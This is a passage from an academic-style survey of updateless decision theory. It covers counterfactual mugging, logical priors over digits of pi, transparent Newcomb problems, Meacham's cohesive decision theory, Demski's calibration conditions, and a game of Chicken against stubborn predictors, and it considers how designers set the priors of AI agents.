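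The designer also doesn't have to regret hearing the result. If she knows she will hear it before she builds the agent, and the predictor examines only the finished agent, she can plan to build a payer after heads and a refuser after tails. That plan has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000, which is $50 more than building a payer without knowing the result.

This calculation fails if the predictor simulates the designer as well as the agent. After heads, the predictor would then work out what this designer would have built on hearing "tails". She would have built a refuser, so the predictor pays no reward and her plan is worth nothing instead of $5,000. A policy of installing a payer even after hearing "tails" is still worth $4,950. The informed designer is now in the same position as Nesov's agent, and the argument for paying applies directly to her. As one commenter on Nesov's post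 puts it, someone who wants to be the sort of person who does X in situation Y had better do X when Y comes up, so a designer who wants to be the sort who installs payers after tails has to install one the first time she hears "tails".

Some people who favour paying appeal to a symmetric variant, in which the predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives $10,000 to an agent that would have paid after the other result. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 for certain, and one that always refuses gains nothing. This is a good argument against always refusing, but a weaker one for paying after tails. If a designer knows that the coin landed tails, and the predictor examines only that designer's agent, the designer can install an agent that pays only after heads. That agent refuses to pay and collects $10,000, which is $100 more than the agent that always pays gains.

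*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* defends the same recommendations but bases them on a consideration from outside decision theory, something like cooperating with one's past self. On that view, an informed designer might install an agent that pays, much as people keep a promise that has become inconvenient. But she never promised anything, since nobody told her about the game before the coin landed. She would have to feel bound by an agreement that her past self would have made if someone had offered it.

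If a designer already knows that the coin landed against her agent when she builds it, and the predictor examines only the agent, then by the build-time standard she should build one that refuses to pay. Recommending an agent that pays requires judging it by a prior she held before she learned the result, and explaining why that earlier prior is the right one. Choosing how far back to go is harder when the bet is about mathematics.

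### A digit of pi in place of the coin

Nesov's follow-up, *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. The predictor reports that the digit is 8 and, because it is even, asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, she would have given $10,000 to an agent that pays when it is even. The digit could not have been odd, but someone who has not calculated it may reasonably treat odd and even as equally likely. Bloom and Demski's *Logical Uncertainty* defines this kind of uncertainty as being unsure what one's beliefs imply. Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty because it assumes that reasoners already know every logical consequence of their beliefs.

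The predictor's task is also less clear with a digit of pi than with a coin. She can run the agent on the input "tails" for a coin, but if the digit is really odd, she has to work out what the agent would do if the digit were even. Nesov suggests that she find the part of the agent's code that checks whether the digit is odd, reverse its answer, and run the altered program. A commenter objects that there is no objective fact about what the agent would do if the digit were even, any more than if 1 were even, so the result depends on how the predictor makes the change. The commenter accepts that there is a fact about what the agent would do if it were merely told that the digit was even. Nesov answers that the change is easy to isolate because one digit of pi, unlike the oddness of 1, has little connection to the rest of what an agent knows.

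The earlier formula still works for the designer if h is her probability that the digit is odd. If she has not calculated the digit, a paying agent is worth $4,950. If she has calculated that it is even and is 99.9% sure of her arithmetic, a paying agent loses about $90 on average. Her prior can therefore include whatever mathematics she has worked out by the time she builds the agent, and she has no reason to accept a bet against a fact she already knows, such as that 0 is even. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) similarly contrasts a "stupid" agent, which cannot calculate the digit and should agree to pay, with a "smart" one.

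The designer has to wait for someone to tell her how a coin landed, but she could find the digit by running a program for a few seconds. Two designers with identical evidence can disagree because one ran her computer for longer. A designer's "beliefs at build time" therefore depend on how much she has thought as well as on what she has seen. Appealing to an idealized reasoner does not obviously help, because a reasoner who knew all of mathematics would reject every bet of this kind that turns out to lose.

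A commenter on Dai's 2009 post proposed that an AI should simply do what its creator would want, but didn't mention that this proposal faces the same difficulty. The AI imagines that its creator had enough time and computing power to write out the best output for every input, and looks up the entry for its own input. For the coin, the entry is "pay", because paying maximized the creator's expected utility when she wrote the code. For the digit, the entry depends on whether the extra computing power also lets the imagined creator work out the digit.

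### When the agent can calculate more than its designer

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) frames the problem as building a successor. A weak AI must write a program that will face the mugging, with the millionth digit of pi in place of the coin. The AI cannot calculate the digit, but its successor will be able to. The AI only has to decide whether the successor should pay, which is the same as deciding whether to accept a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If the AI considers both outcomes equally likely, it should accept the bet, so it should write a successor that pays despite having a proof that the digit is even.

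The successor may find the proof as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4. The post suggests that such an agent would need a fixed "logical prior", a set of weights on mathematical possibilities that it never revises, however much it calculates. It would go on accepting losses for the sake of worlds it knows to be impossible. The post describes this as startling but hard to avoid if the AI is willing to bet on digits at all. One commenter thinks a logical prior is very likely the right answer to "what kind of AI should I write?", but finds it much harder to say which decision theory one should follow oneself. Another suspects that the successor should refuse, because a mathematical discovery changes the agent's view of all its possible worlds, whereas seeing how a coin landed only shows it which of those worlds it is in.

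A fixed logical prior also preserves any mistakes the designer had not yet found. Demski discusses agents based on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them with further calculation. Early on, these probabilities can be almost anything, and Demski calls such a prior "terrible". An agent that always did what it would have committed to at that stage would be following arbitrary judgements. Demski would like the agent to behave as if it had updated whenever that is advantageous. For ordinary observations, he gives a condition for when this happens, which is approximately the condition under which the build-time and later-information standards agree. He has no such result for calculations, partly because it is unclear what should count as an "observation" when an agent is only thinking.

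One proposal is for agents to update on everything they compute but on nothing they observe. Such an agent would pay after a coin toss, but if the bet were on a digit of pi, it would calculate the digit and refuse. To a designer who doesn't know the digit, this agent is worth $4,950 less than one that pays. The proponent accepts that loss because the agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, it still cooperates in the more realistic relatives of Newcomb's problem, and bets on digits of pi are rare. If one did come up, the agent could perhaps bind itself in advance, for example by building another agent to take the bet.

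In one of his three objections, Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on updateless reasoning about mathematics, doubts that there is a sharp line between computing and observing. He cites W. V. Quine's argument against dividing truths into those that hold by meaning and those that depend on the world. For example, an agent might calculate a digit of pi or read it in a printed table. Under the proposal, it would refuse to pay in the first case and pay in the second, though it knows the same thing in both. The proposal's defender replies that the line is clear once one specifies the agent's channel of observation. Specifying the channel tells the agent how to classify the table, but it doesn't explain why the source of the digit should matter. Soto is unsure how much this objection matters in practice.

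He worries more about what other agents will do. Muggings over pi may be rare, but he thinks that bargaining can have the same structure, because an agent can weaken its own position by working out what the other side will do. If he were very sure that all other agents let their choices follow their calculations, he would do the same. He doesn't put a high probability on this, since agents that start from different priors might make commitments before they have thought for long. His remaining objection is that an agent that binds itself in advance has to choose its commitments before it has done much thinking, so it may choose bad ones. The defender answers that updatelessness about logic seems to lead to terrible decisions in the bargaining cases, so these cases give little reason to adopt it.

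Dai has become less confident in the theory he started, and writes in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) that he is "really not sure" whether it is even on the right track. The open problems he lists include how to make the most obvious form of updatelessness about logic work and how to define what would follow if a mathematical statement were true. The theory also assumes that an agent can read its own source code, and he asks how people, who cannot, should reason about the connection between their choices and those of others.

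He also doubts that the theory fits human values. It assumes that an agent's values do not depend on which person or copy it is, but most people seem to care especially about themselves. Someone who has just heard "tails" may not value money that another version of herself would have received. In a 2024 discussion under *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, Dai said he was still undecided whether an agent with selfish values should "freeze" them by becoming updateless relative to the prior it has when it modifies itself.

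## Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and the beliefs of an idealized reasoner

In the ordinary Newcomb problem, an evidential agent gives up the $1,000 in box A because taking only box B is good evidence that B holds $1,000,000. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, two early defenders of causal decision theory, described a version in which the choice no longer provides this evidence, because both boxes are transparent and the agent sees what they hold before it chooses. As before, the predictor has put the $1,000,000 in box B only if she predicted that the agent would take B alone.

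If box B is full, taking it alone yields $1,000,000 and taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. If B is empty, the amounts are $0 and $1,000. A causal agent takes both boxes in either case because its choice cannot change their contents. An evidential agent now does the same, since a choice cannot be evidence about something the agent already knows for certain. A predictor who foresees this leaves B empty. If she is right 99% of the time, as before, both kinds of agent get $1,000 in 99 games out of 100 and average $11,000. An agent that takes only B whatever it sees averages $990,000, although in one game out of 100 it sees that B is empty, takes it anyway, and gets nothing instead of $1,000.

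The agent can react to what it sees, so the problem must specify which reaction the predictor forecasts. Meacham excludes any agent that would take both boxes on seeing the million in B and only B on seeing B empty, because every forecast about such an agent would be wrong. Either forecast would be correct for an agent with the opposite policy, and Meacham assumes that the predictor then leaves B empty. In another common version, the predictor considers only what the agent would do on seeing B full.

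| Policy | Average in Meacham's version | Average if she asks only about a full box |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B, whatever it holds | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Take both, whatever B holds | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Take only B if it is full, otherwise both | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Take both if B is full, otherwise only B | Barred | $10,010 |

In the right-hand column, the best policy is to take the $1,000 whenever the predictor has wrongly left B empty. Leaving the $1,000 behind when B is empty is part of the best policy only if the predictor's forecast depends on what the agent would do in that case. Updating agents fail to follow the best policy in both versions.

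### Rules that recommend themselves

An evidential agent that thinks about the game beforehand expects people who take only B to end up richer than people who take both, yet it expects to take both itself. Meacham treats this as a failure of "self-recommendation", an idea he takes from Brian Skyrms, who pointed out in 1982 that choosing a decision theory for a series of problems is itself a decision problem.

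Meacham defines when a decision rule recommends itself in terms of what he calls comprehensive strategies, each of which picks an act for every decision problem the agent could face. A decision problem consists of the agent's current credences, its current utilities and the acts open to it. From the standpoint of some credences and utilities, a rule recommends itself if the strategies its followers carry out are among those it ranks highest.

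No rule can pass this test from every standpoint. Suppose someone knows that a coin landed heads but expects to forget it before she can bet. She would do best to always bet on heads, but this is no criticism of the rule she follows, because the fault lies in her memory. Meacham excludes such cases, along with cases where agents expect their values to change or expect to break the rule. Even with these exclusions, evidential decision theory fails the test in the transparent-box game. To show that causal decision theory also fails, he uses a puzzle in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, but she loses 10 units if she accepts infinitely many. Accepting any given piece makes her slightly better off whatever she does about the others, so she accepts them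 all and ends at 1 − 10 = −9. If she had stopped after 100 pieces, she would have had almost the whole apple without the penalty.

Some philosophers reply that Eve loses only because she cannot bind herself in advance. Meacham rejects this defence because an agent with that extra option is in a different situation, and doing well in that situation does not excuse a bad result in Eve's. He grants that a theory would not be at fault if no rule could avoid the loss without binding, so he constructs a rule that can.

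### Cohesive decision theory

The "cohesive" expected utility of a comprehensive strategy CS is

CoEU(CS) = Σᵢ ic(wᵢ : CS) · iu(wᵢ)

Here ic stands for the agent's initial credences, iu for its initial utilities, and wᵢ for a possible world. As in Meacham's general formula for expected utility, the colon can be read evidentially or causally. The agent ranks all comprehensive strategies by this sum and does what the best one prescribes for its present decision problem. It ends up doing what it would have bound itself to do at the start, but this requires neither willpower nor an earlier plan.

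Suppose the agent initially didn't know what box B contained and expected the predictor to be right 99% of the time. In Meacham's version of the game, under the evidential form of the theory, the strategy of taking only B has an expected value of $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both boxes. The agent therefore takes only B, even when it sees that B is empty. The causal form gives this answer only if, according to the agent's initial credences, its strategy can still influence the prediction. If the predictor made her prediction before the agent existed, the causal form recommends taking both boxes.

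Meacham also discusses a case by Frank Arntzenius in which evidential agents do worse than causal ones. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. An evidential bettor backs the Red Sox whatever she is told, because she would rather win $2 than $1 and lose $1 than $2. She expects to lose $7 over the series. A causal bettor ignores the announcements, always backs the Yankees and expects to gain $7. A cohesive evidential bettor also backs the Yankees every time and expects to gain $7, because she ranks strategies by credences from before the announcements.

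Meacham's theory resembles the one Dai had published the year before, but Dai's agent treats its choice as the output of a program that others may also be running, and Meacham's theory doesn't mention programs. Meacham's strategies also take the agent's current credences as input, while Dai's take raw observations. Under Meacham's theory, a faulty agent that sees a full box and becomes certain it is empty will therefore do what its strategy prescribes for an empty box.

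An agent may not know what its initial credences were. For this case Meacham offers a second formula:

CoEU₂(CS) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) · Σⱼ icᵢ(wⱼ : CS) · u(wⱼ)

The agent considers each set of initial credences icᵢ that it might have had, scores the strategy by each using its current utilities u, and weights the scores by cr(icᵢ), its current credence that it started from that set. For example, suppose an agent is 60% sure that it began by believing the predictor was 99% accurate, and 40% sure that it began by believing she guesses at random. Taking only B scores 0.6 × $990,000 + 0.4 × $500,000 = $794,000, and taking both scores 0.6 × $11,000 + 0.4 × $501,000 = $207,000. Under this rule, evidence about the agent's own origins can change what it should do, so an AI might have to switch strategies if its makers show it its original settings.

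### Whose initial credences

Both formulas depend on what "initial credences" means, and Meacham considers three readings.

The relevant credences could be the ones the agent actually had first. Meacham finds this uncomfortable because it seems arbitrary to defer to one's first credences rather than, say, one's last. A person's first credences are at least her own, but an AI's may be whatever an engineer typed into a file, and on this reading the AI always defers to those. Some errors in them do little harm. Suppose the engineer gave only one chance in 10,000 that the predictor is 99% reliable and otherwise assumed that she guesses. The AI would then take both boxes in its first game. But if it first watched her forecast 20 other players correctly, a record more than 800,000 times as likely from a reliable predictor as from a guesser, the best strategy by the engineer's credences would be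 to take only B (provided that the predictor forecasts what the AI does after seeing such a record). If the engineer had instead given zero probability to her being reliable, no record could make taking only B the best strategy by those credences.

Other errors persist because they concern how credences should relate to one another. David Lewis's Principal Principle requires a person's credence in an event to match what she takes its chance to be. In his later paper on ur-priors, Meacham observes that credences which violate the principle typically still violate it after updating. An AI might start out certain that the predictor has a 99% chance of being right but have only 50% credence that she will be. If it defers to those initial credences, it takes both boxes because it expects to get $1,000 more that way.

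Meacham finds it more attractive to read the initial credences as the agent's evidence-free prior, what it ought to believe with no evidence. The engineer's file then has no authority, and the mismatch with the known chance disappears because nobody ought to have started with the mismatched credences. What replaces the file depends on whether all agents have the same evidence-free prior. Objective Bayesians hold that they do, so AIs from rival companies should use one prior, and an engineer's job is to find it. For them, Meacham sketches a "global" version of his theory, in which a single strategy assigns acts to every possible agent and each agent performs the acts assigned to it. Subjective Bayesians allow different agents to have different evidence-free priors. Something must then determine a particular AI's prior, and the engineer's choice is an obvious candidate, so it regains much of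 its importance. She would still have to remove whatever she or the system had learned from data, which could be hard for a system that had no usable credences until it was trained on large amounts of text.

The remaining reading, which Meacham credits to Dennis Whitcomb, uses the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation, making the theory an "ideal observer" account of prudence. For an AI, someone would have to decide which features of its situation the ideal subject shares, such as its limited computing power or the fact that a certain company built it. Meacham adds that one might also use the ideal subject's initial utilities. These would then replace the engineer's goals as well as her beliefs, and a designer who wants an agent to serve her purposes has little reason to accept that.

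### Contents written into the credences

The three readings give different answers when the agent's initial credences already reflect what the boxes hold. Meacham used this variant to defend evidential decision theory. In the same position, a cohesive evidential agent's choice depends heavily on its initial credences.

Suppose an engineer writes the fact that box B is empty into an AI's starting credences. If the AI defers to its actual first credences, it evaluates every strategy on the assumption that B is empty. Taking only B is then worth nothing and taking both boxes is worth $1,000, so the AI takes both, as the predictor foresaw when she left B empty. Taking both would also have been $1,000 better if the engineer had written that B was full. If the engineer had written nothing about B's contents, the AI would have taken only B when facing the same predictor.

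An evidence-free prior gives the opposite verdict. Without evidence, nobody should be certain what a particular box contains, so the AI disregards the engineer's line, compares $990,000 with $11,000, and takes only B. For an ideal subject, the answer is unclear because it depends on whether "the agent's situation" includes having come into existence already informed about the boxes.

The choice changes only when the first credences are very close to certainty. Suppose the engineer's line comes from a report that is wrong one time in 100, for reasons unrelated to the forecast, and the AI's first credences give it exactly that weight. If the report is "empty", taking only B still has an expected value of $500,000, because the AI's own strategy is strong evidence against the report. Taking both has an expected value of $1,102. Taking both is better only if the report is wrong less than about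 one time in 99,000. The greatest risk for a designer who defers to an agent's first credences therefore comes from credences that leave no room for doubt.

### Why obey credences one no longer holds?

Several people have objected to Meacham that an agent should do what seems reasonable by its current credences, not defer to its initial ones. He replies that this depends on what "reasonable" means. If it means maximizing expected utility in the standard way, the objection assumes the theory he disputes. If it means following cohesive decision theory, the agent is already doing what is reasonable by its current credences. If someone instead wants a reason to believe cohesive decision theory at all, he answers that it deserves belief to the extent that it gives the intuitively right recommendations.

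Some versions of the complaint rest on a misunderstanding. In MacAskill's example from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, a woman expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but tastes both and prefers hummus. He argues that judging by her prior absurdly implies she should still eat avocado. Demski replies in a comment that the best strategy by the woman's prior already responds to what she learns, as does the clinic's "treat if the test is positive".

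MacAskill's better-known example is harder to answer. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right, and taking Right costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put a bomb in Left if she forecast that the agent would take Right. The agent sees the bomb. Judged from before the forecast, a strategy of taking Left saves $100 almost every time and kills the agent once in 10²⁴ cases. It is better than taking Right unless the agent considers death worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. If the agent doesn't, a theory that ranks strategies this way recommends taking Left and burning to death to save $100, even though the agent can see the bomb. MacAskill aimed the example at Yudkowsky and Soares, but Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, notes that Meacham's theory has the same consequence.

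As with the transparent boxes, the recommendation depends on exactly what the predictor forecasts. A commenter on MacAskill's essay points out that if the predictor simulated an agent looking at an empty Left box, a real agent that sees a bomb knows the predictor has made a mistake and can take Right without changing the forecast. Schmied restates the case so that the predictor forecasts what the agent will do on seeing the bomb, which restores the recommendation to take Left.

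Meacham's reply shows that the complaint alone does not refute his theory. But the reply makes the case for his theory depend on intuitions about examples, and many people's intuitions about the bomb are at least as strong as any intuition in favour of leaving $1,000 beside an empty box. Meacham admits that his rules also have counterintuitive consequences.

The complaint is strongest if the initial credences are the first ones the agent had. An AI that discovers a typo in its original file has an excellent reason to stop deferring to it. The complaint is weaker if the initial credences are an evidence-free prior. An agent that has updated correctly has credences equal to that prior conditional on all its evidence, so it has only learned which of the worlds the prior allowed is actual, and has not come to think the prior mistaken. It may still ask why worlds that it knows are not actual should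 influence its choice, and Meacham gives no answer apart from the examples.

### Putting a procedure into a problem

Demski's 2026 essay *Coherent Care* looks for better grounds than intuition by asking what a decision problem is. Philosophers who think of decision theory as advice need only describe a "decision-point", which consists of the agent's beliefs, preferences and available acts at that moment. Demski prefers to think as a designer, and defines a decision procedure as a function from decision-points to acts, and a decision problem as a function from decision procedures to outcomes. An outcome consists of a utility and a world that records what happened. It may depend on chance and on what the procedure does at several decision-points, including some that a predictor only imagines, but not on the procedure's code.

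The transparent-box game fits this definition. For any procedure, the game computes what the procedure would do on seeing a full box, fills B accordingly with 99% reliability, runs the procedure again on B's actual contents, and pays out. The smoking lesion problem does not fit. In it, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, and smoking is correlated with cancer. But if everyone followed causal decision theory, everyone who enjoyed smoking even a little would smoke, with or without the lesion, and the correlation would disappear. A causal agent who knows how she and people like her choose therefore cannot believe the problem's statistics. Demski calls a problem calibrated for a procedure when the beliefs it supplies match what happens once the procedure is in use. He thinks it is unfair to misinform an agent and then hold its mistakes against it.

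He offers two ways to make this precise. Under observation calibration, the agent's beliefs after an observation must match the frequencies among worlds where the observation is true. Under subjective-state calibration, the agent's beliefs in a given state must match the frequencies among all occasions when the procedure is consulted in that state, whether or not the observation is true.

Observation calibration and subjective-state calibration differ in how they treat imaginary observations. Suppose an agent that always takes both boxes plays 1,000 games. In each game the predictor imagines the agent looking at a full box, and in ten games she errs and fills B. An agent that is certain B is full whenever it seems to see a full box satisfies observation calibration, because B is full in every world where the observation is true. But the agent is in that state 1,010 times, 1,000 of them imagined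 and ten real, and B is empty in 990 of them. Subjective-state calibration therefore requires the agent to know that it may be imaginary and to doubt what it sees. How much it should doubt depends on whether we count games or occurrences of the state. B is full in 1% of the games but in about 2% of the occurrences, since each of the ten games with a full box contains two. Demski dislikes having to build a choice between these counting methods into the definition.

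Observation calibration favours updateless agents. If one scores procedures by their average over the whole problem, taking only B wins in Meacham's version of the game, and paying wins in counterfactual mugging. Subjective-state calibration is more favourable to updating agents, because an agent that knows it may be part of the predictor's imagination has its own reason to take only B when it sees what looks like a full box. Demski prefers observation calibration because it seems more general. He argues that almost any problem that meets subjective-state calibration can be rewritten to meet observation calibration through "superconditioning", which treats a change of belief as ordinary updating in a larger space of possibilities. He thinks this requires only that no probability rise from zero. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, proves that when one prior leads to a set of possible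 later beliefs, the prior and that set must also satisfy a general form of the reflection principle, which ties present credences to expected future ones. The rewriting may therefore require more than Demski suggests when a problem consults the agent in several states. Demski is open to the two calibration conditions being equally general.

He also concedes that although each observation-calibrated problem has an updateless procedure that does best on it, no single procedure does best on all of them, because the problem does not specify the prior and the procedure has to supply it. In counterfactual mugging, for example, an agent that has heard "tails" is certain of tails whether the coin was fair, which makes paying the best policy, or had only a 0.5% chance of landing heads, which makes refusing the best. The agent cannot tell from its present beliefs which problem it is in unless they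 also record the original odds. Evidential decision theory requires nothing beyond the decision-point, and causal decision theory adds only causal information. Demski suggests that the prior might be stored in the agent's state alongside its current beliefs, but someone must still choose which prior to store, which is the question Meacham tried to answer with his three readings.

The probabilities in a decision problem must also be attributed to someone. Demski calls them objective, but adds that some person imagines the problem. When a designer tests a procedure on a problem she imagines, the probabilities are her evaluating prior, and an agent calibrated for that problem may be badly miscalibrated for the one it meets. Demski accepts that agents can be deeply mistaken and that Bayesian updating is not guaranteed to correct them eventually. He would give up calibration only in exchange for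 a theory of when agents learn.

### Acts and policies as separate questions

Many philosophers think this dispute confuses the question of which acts are right with the question of which decision procedure to run. MacAskill compares the first to the rule that decides who has won at chess and the second to advice that helps people win. Causal and evidential decision theory are proposals about which acts are right, he argues, so it is odd to treat a theory about which procedure to run as their rival. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog says more bluntly in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) that decision theories concern which decisions are wise, and that how to program an AI is a separate matter.

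In *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*, Cole Wyeth distinguishes between the best act, the best policy and the best agent to build. He would take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb problem if he knew he was not in a simulation, but he thinks someone designing an agent for a universe full of such predictors should make it take only one. On this view, a person standing in front of an empty transparent box should take the $1,000, even though the designer should have built an agent that leaves the money.

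Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, examines arguments that a way of deliberating is beneficial and that acting on it is therefore rational. Demski wants to draw the same inference and gives two arguments. The first is that we cannot tell from a decision-point alone whether anyone could ever be in it, so advice about an isolated act may concern a situation that cannot arise. The second is that an agent is a collection of decisions with a common purpose, and good advice should not make them work against one another.

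The point about isolated acts is not enough to support his conclusion. Someone who separates the two questions can agree that every problem should come with an account of how agents get into it, and still ask what is best for an agent that is already in it and has seen an empty box. The argument from common purpose depends on what the agent cares about. Demski himself suggests that an agent might care about money only in the real world, whichever world that turns out to be. Such an agent could refuse the counterfactual mugger without any conflict among its decisions.

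Judging acts and dispositions separately appeals to a designer because she can leave the dispute about rational acts to philosophers and build whatever has the best policy. But she must still evaluate policies by some set of beliefs. Schmied objects to MacAskill's proposal to separate the two judgments because once a causal theorist learns that a deterministic coin in counterfactual mugging landed tails, she will think a disposition to pay is as bad as the act of paying.

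## A game of Chicken against a predictor the designer has misjudged

An agent that keeps acting on an old prior needs that prior to be right about whom it will meet. Macé and colleagues study a version of Chicken in which the best policy depends on one such belief. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can dare (keep going) or swerve. A predictor moves first, and Alice, the agent, sees his move before making her own.

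The predictor is one of two types. A normal predictor foresees Alice's policy perfectly and makes the best move for himself in response. The other type dares regardless of her policy. Macé and colleagues call this type "crazy", but "stubborn" is closer to what they mean, since the type includes predictors who dare because they have misread Alice.

In the game tree, chance first picks the predictor's type, which is stubborn with probability p. The predictor then dares or swerves. Finally, Alice replies, having seen his move but not his type.

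| Predictor's move | Alice's reply | Alice's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Swerves | Dares | 0 |
| Swerves | Swerves | Below 0 |
| Dares | Swerves | −1 |
| Dares | Dares | −10 |

Alice should dare if the predictor swerves, so the only choice left for her policy is what she does if he dares. If she would dare anyway, a normal predictor foresees a crash and swerves, so she crashes only with stubborn predictors. If she would swerve, both types dare and she always loses 1.

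V(always dare) = (1 − p) · 0 + p · (−10) = −10p

V(yield to a dare) = −1

Always daring is therefore the better policy when p is below 1/10.

### The cost of a wrong estimate

Suppose a designer installs a value of p in Alice, who then follows the policy with the highest ex ante value.

| Installed p | True p | Alice's policy | Value expected by Alice | True value | Loss from the wrong prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
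| 2% | 2% | Always dare | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2% | 30% | Always dare | −0.2 | −3 | 2 |
| 30% | 2% | Yield | −1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| 30% | 30% | Yield | −1 | −1 | 0 |

An error is harmless if the installed and true figures fall on the same side of the threshold, so an Alice with 2% installed still plays perfectly well when the true figure is 9%. If the error crosses the threshold, wrongly daring loses her 10p − 1 per meeting, where p is the true figure, and this can be as much as 9, while wrongly yielding loses her 1 − 10p, which is never more than 1.

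The smaller error, wrongly yielding, is harder to notice, though. Both types of predictor dare against an Alice who yields, so her record looks the same whether 2% or 30% of predictors are stubborn. If she wrongly dares, she crashes in 30 meetings out of 100 instead of the two she expected, and her designer will soon find out.

For a single meeting, a designer who is unsure of p can use her average estimate of it, because each policy's value is linear in p. If she thinks p is either 2% or 30%, and assigns a probability above 2/7 to 30%, she should make Alice yield.

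An updating agent gets −1 in all four rows, whatever its prior about the two types. Once the predictor has dared, the agent swerves because −1 is better than −10, and a normal predictor foresees this and dares. The updateless agent does 0.8 better than this if its designer correctly installs a prior of 2%, but 2 worse if she installs 2% when the truth is 30%. In this game, updating protects an agent from its designer's mistakes about the predictor, but it also makes the agent yield to everyone. The clinic's software showed that updating does not always protect against such mistakes.

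### Crashing into a known type

When an always-daring Alice sees the predictor dare, she knows it is stubborn, because a normal predictor would have swerved. She will lose 10 by daring and would lose only 1 by swerving. She dares anyway, because her policy had the highest value before the game, when most of the possible predictors were normal.

A dare identifies a stubborn predictor only because Alice's policy is to dare back. If her policy were to swerve, normal predictors would dare too, and a dare would not distinguish the two types. Daring back therefore doesn't waste useful knowledge, though ignoring evidence that normal predictors could not imitate would. If all stubborn predictors wore a badge that nobody else could get, the best policy by the same prior would be to swerve when she sees the badge and dare otherwise. That policy is worth −p, or −0.02 when p is 2%, and an updateless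 Alice would follow it.

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar case in 1984. One of two people on an island has a bomb and enslaves the other by threatening to set it off. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats, which makes threatening him pointless. Then the bomber forgets this, threatens him over a coconut and, when he refuses, blows them both up. Parfit thought it was rational for the slave to acquire the disposition but irrational to act on it at the end. MacAskill proposes the same split between dispositions and acts.

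### A type of predictor Alice has not thought of

Macé and colleagues are mainly interested in an Alice who has never thought of stubborn predictors. She starts out believing that always daring makes every predictor swerve. Then a predictor dares, and the possibility of a stubborn one occurs to her. (It might also occur to her that her eyes have deceived her, but they set this aside.)

Her situation now depends on what she has conceived of as well as what she has seen, which gives three possible histories:

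1. The predictor swerved, and Alice has thought only of normal predictors.
2. The predictor dared, and she has still thought only of normal predictors.
3. The predictor dared, and she has thought of both types.

Alice never reaches the second history, because a dare always makes her think of the stubborn type. That history is part of the game as she first imagined it. A policy has to cover all three histories, and a normal predictor foresees the whole policy. If Alice would dare in every history, he swerves, and she never thinks of the stubborn type. If she would swerve in the third history, he dares, knowing that his dare will lead her to that history.

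A closed-minded updateless agent keeps to its plan even when its awareness grows, so a closed-minded Alice dares in the third history. Her policy is worth −10p, the same as if her designer had installed a p of zero. Closed-mindedness is also not always well defined. If an agent learns of a rule that makes its planned act impossible, it can't follow the plan and needs a fallback, such as the nearest policy it can still carry out.

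An open-minded updateless agent considers the policies consistent with what it has already done and follows the one that is best under the prior it now thinks it should have started with. Suppose Alice now thinks she should have given the stubborn type probability r. Daring in the third history is then worth −10r, and swerving is worth −1. If she thinks she should have treated the two types as equally likely, r is 1/2, so daring is worth −5 and she swerves.

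Open-mindedness is very different from updating. If Alice decides that r should have been 5%, she revises her prior to include a possibility she had missed, but she doesn't treat the dare she has just seen as evidence for it. She therefore compares −0.5 with −1 and dares, although the dare she has seen means that she is certain to crash.

### Exploiting an open mind

A normal predictor can take advantage of an open-minded Alice. If r is above 1/10, he dares in order to make her think of the stubborn type, and she swerves. She gets −1, when she would have got 0 by continuing to dare. Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable in this sense if an adversary's best policy is to expand the agent's awareness and, by the agent's new beliefs, the policy it then prefers does worse against that adversary than its old one did.

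| What Alice does in the third history | Against a normal predictor | Against a stubborn predictor | Average if r is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dares | 0 | −10 | −3 |
| Swerves | −1 | −1 | −1 |

With r at 30%, no policy is both ex ante optimal and free from exploitation. Swerving gives Alice a higher average payoff than daring, but it lets normal predictors exploit her. When r is below 1/10 there is no conflict, since Alice goes on daring anyway. The same conflict can arise in other games if an adversary can benefit by making an agent aware of something that changes its choice, and if the new choice is worse for the agent against that adversary but better on average over all the situations it might have been in.

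One compromise is an agent that is open-minded except where a change of policy would let others exploit it. In this game, that agent always dares. Macé and colleagues think it puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation. At r = 30%, swerving leaves Alice 1 worse off than daring in 70% of meetings and 9 better off in the other 30%, so always daring gives up an average of 2.7 per meeting to save 0.7. If Alice endorses her revised prior, she has no perspective of her own from which refusing to be exploited looks worthwhile.

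Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher who had written earlier about the danger of hasty commitments, objected to the proposal. He argued that someone who knows an agent is open-minded can threaten it in a way it has never considered, wait for its awareness to grow and get it to give in. A defender replied that Alice would also have chosen to yield if she had known about stubborn predictors from the beginning, and that normal predictors would have exploited her then too. Her ignorance therefore did not create the weakness, and others gain only by telling her things she would have wanted to know.

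The reply is convincing if r is close to the true frequency. But suppose only 2% of predictors are stubborn and Alice, surprised, sets r to 1/2. She then yields to everyone and loses 0.8 per meeting, the same as when her designer gave her a prior of 30%. Her policy is optimal only according to her revised prior, so the defence of open-mindedness depends on how well she can set that prior.

### How likely the new possibility should have been

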